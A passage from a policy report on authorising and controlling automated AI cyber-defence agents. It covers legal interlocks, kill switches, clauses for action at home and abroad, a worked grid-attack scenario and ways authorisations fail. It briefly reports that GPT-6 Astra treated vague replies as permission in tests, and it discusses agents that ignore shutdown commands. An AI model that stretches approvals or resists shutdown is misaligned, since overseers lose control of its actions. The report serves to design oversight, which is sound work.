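*t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX*

The paper does not define *t*, but it is presumably how long the system has been acting alone. *Externality* is the effect on other people's systems. Because the formula joins its conditions with "or", high confidence cannot make up for serious effects on a neighbouring country, as it could in a scoring scheme that added the four values together.

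The paper's formula has three weaknesses for the ministry's purposes. First, the paper gives no values for the limits, so each operator has to choose them. Second, the formula needs a default for missing information, because a system that has no data on who else uses a server may report an externality of zero. The ministry should count "unknown" as over the limit. Third, the formula treats effects abroad as a matter of degree, whereas on the French view any unauthorised entry is a breach, however slight. The drafters should therefore set the limit at zero for entry into foreign machines.

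The paper contradicts itself on deception, listing it both among the actions a system may take automatically and among the events that should make it ask a person. The system can probably place a decoy file on the ministry's own server automatically, but should probably ask a person before using a decoy that runs code on the thief's computer.

Software can exceed a written envelope unless something enforces the limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing them through an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Officials write the limits as clauses that a computer can apply. Before the agent can carry out an act, a separate component called the "legal interlock" checks it against these clauses and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a named person. If that person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the act they saw.

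Under this arrangement the agent never interprets the answer, so it could not treat a vague reply as permission the way GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in AISI's tests. For the most serious acts, a clause can require separate approval from two people, such as a commander and a legal officer.

AULA also includes what the paper calls a legal kill switch. When an official withdraws the agent's authority, or an event such as an unauthorised change to the model ends it, the interlock blocks every further act. Agents that the first agent created lose their authority at the same time. The system records when the authority ended and when the activity stopped, so the ministry can measure the delay. If the delay in a drill is four minutes, the ministry knows that its software can act unlawfully for that long.

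The proposal is untested, and the simulation meant to compare its configurations has not yet taken place. It also relies partly on other organisations' interlocks to block an agent whose authority has lapsed. A rented server that criminals use will not have such an interlock, so for action abroad the ministry would have to rely entirely on its own gate.

The three proposals work fairly well together. The NCSC's grading sorts the actions, the envelope records the limits, and the interlock enforces them. None of them determines whether an action against another state is lawful, so the ministry's lawyers still have to answer the second and third questions.

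### The clauses

Each authorisation should cover one action, described by its technique, and name the official accountable for it. Blycha and colleagues draw a useful model from Australian defence department policy, which requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI and a document for each transfer of that role. An authorisation should lapse when the named official leaves the role, unless a successor has signed for it.

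The trigger should consist of facts that a machine can observe, such as "two substation controllers have stopped responding within five minutes". A phrase like "a serious attack is under way" leaves the decision to whoever programs the system. The clause should also specify the evidence required, including at least one source that an attacker on the network cannot reach. Tripwires make good evidence for action at home. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports the NCSC's advice to place them where no legitimate user would go, so that few innocent people set them off. A tripwire can justify isolating the machine that touched it, but not action against a server abroad, because it is weak evidence of who was controlling that machine.

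The drafters should list the targets the system may act on and forbid all others. A separate list of forbidden targets, such as hospitals and embassies, is still worth having in case someone adds a hospital's server to the first list by mistake. Each entry needs a date and the name of whoever checked it.

The clause limiting effects should set a number where possible. It might allow the system to isolate up to five machines an hour, or to suspend one process without deleting any data. It should also forbid the system from changing its own limits.

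Every action needs a time limit, and the drafters must decide what happens if it expires before anyone has responded. The action should end in whichever state does less harm while unattended. A suspended server abroad should restart, because the suspension harms a third party. But if the system has disconnected a substation from the internet, it should stay disconnected, since reconnecting it automatically could let the attacker back in.

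Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the system alone, but restarting it should require the approval of the official who signed the rule. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx wants someone who can stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 says organisations should be able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. This lets an analyst stop an agent that ignores a shutdown command.

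The log should allow an outsider to reconstruct what happened. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose recording the event, the data the system received, its assessment, its action, and the versions of the model and the rule in force, and protecting the record cryptographically against changes. The ministry should also log when the system considered acting and did not. Without these entries, reviewers see only the cases that passed the threshold for action and cannot judge whether that threshold is too high or too low.

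A notice clause sets out who will notify an affected state, through which channel and by what deadline. The notice should identify the machine, the time and how to reverse the effect. States have had a UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents since 2024, which helps if someone has checked that the contact details work. The NCSC also advises organisations to make it easy for third parties to see where an agent's activity comes from, Professional Security reports. Secret services will dislike this, but it could keep another state's defence from mistaking a response for a new attack. Before taking a countermeasure, a state must normally call on the responsible state to stop, and a notice sent afterwards does not replace that call.

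The authorisation should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if its basis changes. A new version of the model, a new tool, a new connection to the network or a single wrong action should suspend it until someone has reviewed it. A change in relations with another government should also suspend any rule that depends on a finding about that government.

### An attack on a regional electricity grid

Suppose a company in state A runs a regional grid with 40 substation controllers. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the controllers begin to fail, one every three minutes. Engineers have calculated that the region will lose power when 20 have failed, which gives the defenders about an hour. The commands causing the failures come from three servers in state C, which has nothing to do with the attack, and nobody knows who rented them.

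A's ministry has already put six possible actions through the procedure:

| Action | Where it takes effect | Level of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the three servers' addresses | The grid's own network | Software acts alone; an analyst reviews it later | The block breaches no obligation and an analyst can lift it in seconds |
| Isolate an infected office computer | The grid's own network | Software acts alone, up to five machines an hour | A mistake costs one person some work, and the cap prevents a mass shutdown |
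| Cut the substations' outside data connections | The grid's own network, with possible effects on a neighbouring grid | Human on the loop, with two minutes to object | A repair crew may be using a connection, and a duty engineer can find out quickly |
| Redirect the malware's traffic to a server in A | The grid's own network | Human in the loop: an engineer | The malware may destroy data when it loses contact with its controller, so someone must examine it first |
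| Enter the servers in C to trace the attacker | State C | Human in the loop: a senior official with legal advice | Entry alone may breach C's sovereignty, and tracing will not save the controllers |
| Disable the servers in C | State C, and anywhere that depends on them | Human in the loop: a minister, after consulting the foreign ministry | Only necessity could excuse it towards C, and several of its conditions need live judgement |

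The first action runs at once but achieves little, because the attackers also reach the controllers through a supplier's maintenance connection. After three minutes a second controller has failed, which meets the trigger for the third action. The duty engineer does not object, and at 02:05 the system cuts the outside connections.

This would usually end the attack. The ministry then could not justify disabling the servers in C, because it would have found another way to protect the grid.

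Suppose the failures continue. The attackers have found mobile modems that were once fitted to the controllers for remote maintenance. The mobile operator needs two hours to disconnect the modems, and crews would need as long to reach the substations. By 02:10 the engineers understand the problem. Disabling the servers would take five minutes, so the minister has about 45 minutes to decide.

An official uses that time to phone the hosting company. Its night manager confirms that one customer rents all three servers and nobody else uses them, but will not switch them off without a court order. The foreign ministry reaches C's contact point, which cannot get an order before morning. The minister now knows that a suspension will hurt no other customer and that the alternatives will come too late. She can approve a 30-minute suspension and renew it until the modems are off. C may still dispute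 the plea, but A can explain what it knew and what it tried.

The two authorisations might read as follows.

| Clause | Cutting the substations' outside connections | Suspending the servers in C |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | The grid company's security director, by name | The minister, by name |
| Trigger and evidence | Two controllers fail within five minutes, and a meter outside the data network confirms it | Failures continue after the connections are off, and engineers confirm that nothing at home will work in time |
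| Control | The system waits two minutes for an objection, or acts at once if three controllers fail within a minute | The minister approves each suspension |
| Permitted targets | Connections on a list that engineers check every month | Servers that have sent commands to the controllers in the past ten minutes |
| Forbidden targets | Lines that carry safety signals between grids; emergency telephones | Any server whose location or other users officials cannot establish |
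| Limit on effects | No change to relay settings or power switches | Suspension only, without deleting, changing or copying data |
| Duration | An engineer decides within four hours; until then the connections stay off | 30 minutes; the servers then restart unless the minister renews the suspension |
| Who can stop it | Any duty engineer | The minister, the foreign ministry's duty officer or the operator at the controls |
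| Log | Inputs, assessment, action, software and rule versions, and objections | The same, with the evidence the minister saw and the calls to C |
| Notice | An automatic message to neighbouring grid operators | C's contact point beforehand, and the hosting company with instructions for restarting |
| Expiry and review | Six months, or any change to the software or the network | The end of this incident |

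In a faster attack, 20 controllers might fail within five minutes. The system would cut the connections without waiting, but nobody would have time to find out who else used the servers, so under these rules the system would leave them alone. The region might then lose power, and people could die in a long blackout. But if the servers also ran C's ambulance dispatch, shutting them down automatically might kill people there.

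State A can reduce the risk beforehand. Help Net Security reports that Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which requires a justification for every connection and feature. A review of that kind would have found the modems. A could also ask C to agree in advance that C's own response centre will suspend a server within seconds of receiving a signed request with specified evidence. With C's consent, the suspension would not breach its sovereignty, and its response centre could check who else used the server. A cannot reach such an agreement with every country, but it could start with those whose hosting companies its attackers use most.

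### How authorisations fail

A sound authorisation can become unsound even if its text stays the same, and the target list goes out of date fastest. Hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another, so a server that belonged to a hostile group in March may belong to a dentist in June. The first sign is usually a complaint from a stranger, after the damage has happened. The ministry can find the problem earlier by checking 50 random entries each month. If five have changed hands, about a tenth of the list is probably wrong, and the system should stop using the list until someone has checked the rest.

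When officials approve requests out of habit, the log records them spending less and less time on each one, almost never refusing, and rarely opening the evidence. Blycha and colleagues propose recording each approval against a named person and capping the number of requests. If requests flood in, the system would narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver. The cap is sensible, but an attacker could trigger the flood himself to get the agent's powers reduced just before the real attack. The ministry should make sure that the agent can still carry out basic blocking and isolation when its powers are narrowed. Naming the approver makes a careless decision traceable but does not improve it, and Blycha and colleagues concede that their design does not control how well people evaluate what they receive.

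Gradual widening is harder to notice, because each step looks reasonable. After a near miss, someone raises the time limit from ten minutes to twelve. Later, someone lets the system act on a whole range of addresses because the attacker keeps changing address. If the ministry raises a limit by 25% every quarter, it will be about six times the original after two years. Officials are mostly pushed towards widening, because they notice every unnecessary request that wakes them at night but may never hear about a request that the system should have made and did not. Measuring both kinds of error, as Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest, would help. Reviewers should also compare each new version with the first one that lawyers approved, and ask all six questions again about any increase in power.

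The last failure occurs when attackers learn the rule and exploit it. In the grid example, an attacker who wants the substations offline can make two controllers fail, and the defence will cut the connections without the attacker having to break into every substation. The warning signs are a trigger that fires without any further attack, or several responses in a row that harm the same third party. For each trigger, the drafters should therefore ask what someone would gain by setting it off on purpose. They can keep the thresholds secret and require approval after the second activation in a day, but if an attacker could use the rule to damage another country, a person must approve the action every time.

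### Whether anyone can foresee the context

Some critics would reject standing authorisations altogether, because nobody writing a rule in advance can know the circumstances of a future attack. Stroppa makes this argument about essential interests, and it also applies to target lists and limits on harm.

Blycha and colleagues reply that people can exercise judgement in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which a broker's computer may buy and sell shares has already decided on every trade within those limits. Organisations have long controlled large workforces in the same way, by delegating authority with a defined scope.

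The comparison with a share trader makes automated defence look better than it is. The trader's computer can read the price, which is mainly what the decision depends on, and a mistake mostly costs the trader's own money. Whether to disable a server depends on who else uses it, which the computer often cannot determine, and a mistake hurts someone who never agreed to the arrangement.

Blycha and colleagues accept that a clause can leave out something that turns out to matter. Their example is an agent running an online shop under two limits, a maximum value for each deal and a list of approved customers. The agent could respect both and still mislead customers about prices. Forbidding everything that is not on a list keeps the system away from servers nobody has considered, but it does not help if an approved server has started to carry ambulance calls since the approval.

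AULA's remedy is a second check, in which software compares the proposed act with a standard written in ordinary language and refers doubtful cases to a person. This could catch some cases the clauses missed, but the software can misjudge cases too, and it has no more information about the server's new users than the first check had.

Defenders of automation can answer that people often make poor live decisions too, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* and the OpenAI staff who let the test continue did. An official woken in the night may know less about the law than the lawyers who spent a month on the rule, and is more likely to follow the recommendation on the screen.

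Both sides are right about different facts. Some facts seldom change between January and June: what a block does to the ministry's own network, which treaties bind the state and how a tool behaves on a test machine. A team with time and lawyers will judge these better than a tired official. Other facts can change within a day, including who is using a foreign server, who ordered the attack and whether the other government is willing to help. A rule written in January cannot contain them. A live decision is better on these points only if the official can find something out, as the minister did through the call to the hosting company. If the official has no more information than the software, the official's approval does not improve the decision, and the state should not act abroad.

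The ministry could test this division by writing 40 realistic incidents and having a panel with full information and plenty of time decide the right response to each. It would then apply the draft authorisation to the incidents, and separately give them to duty officials at night under time pressure. If the draft authorisation leads to fewer serious mistakes than the officials make on a class of domestic actions, the ministry has a good reason to automate that class. For actions abroad, it should look at which facts the officials asked for before they got a case right, because the software would need the same facts.
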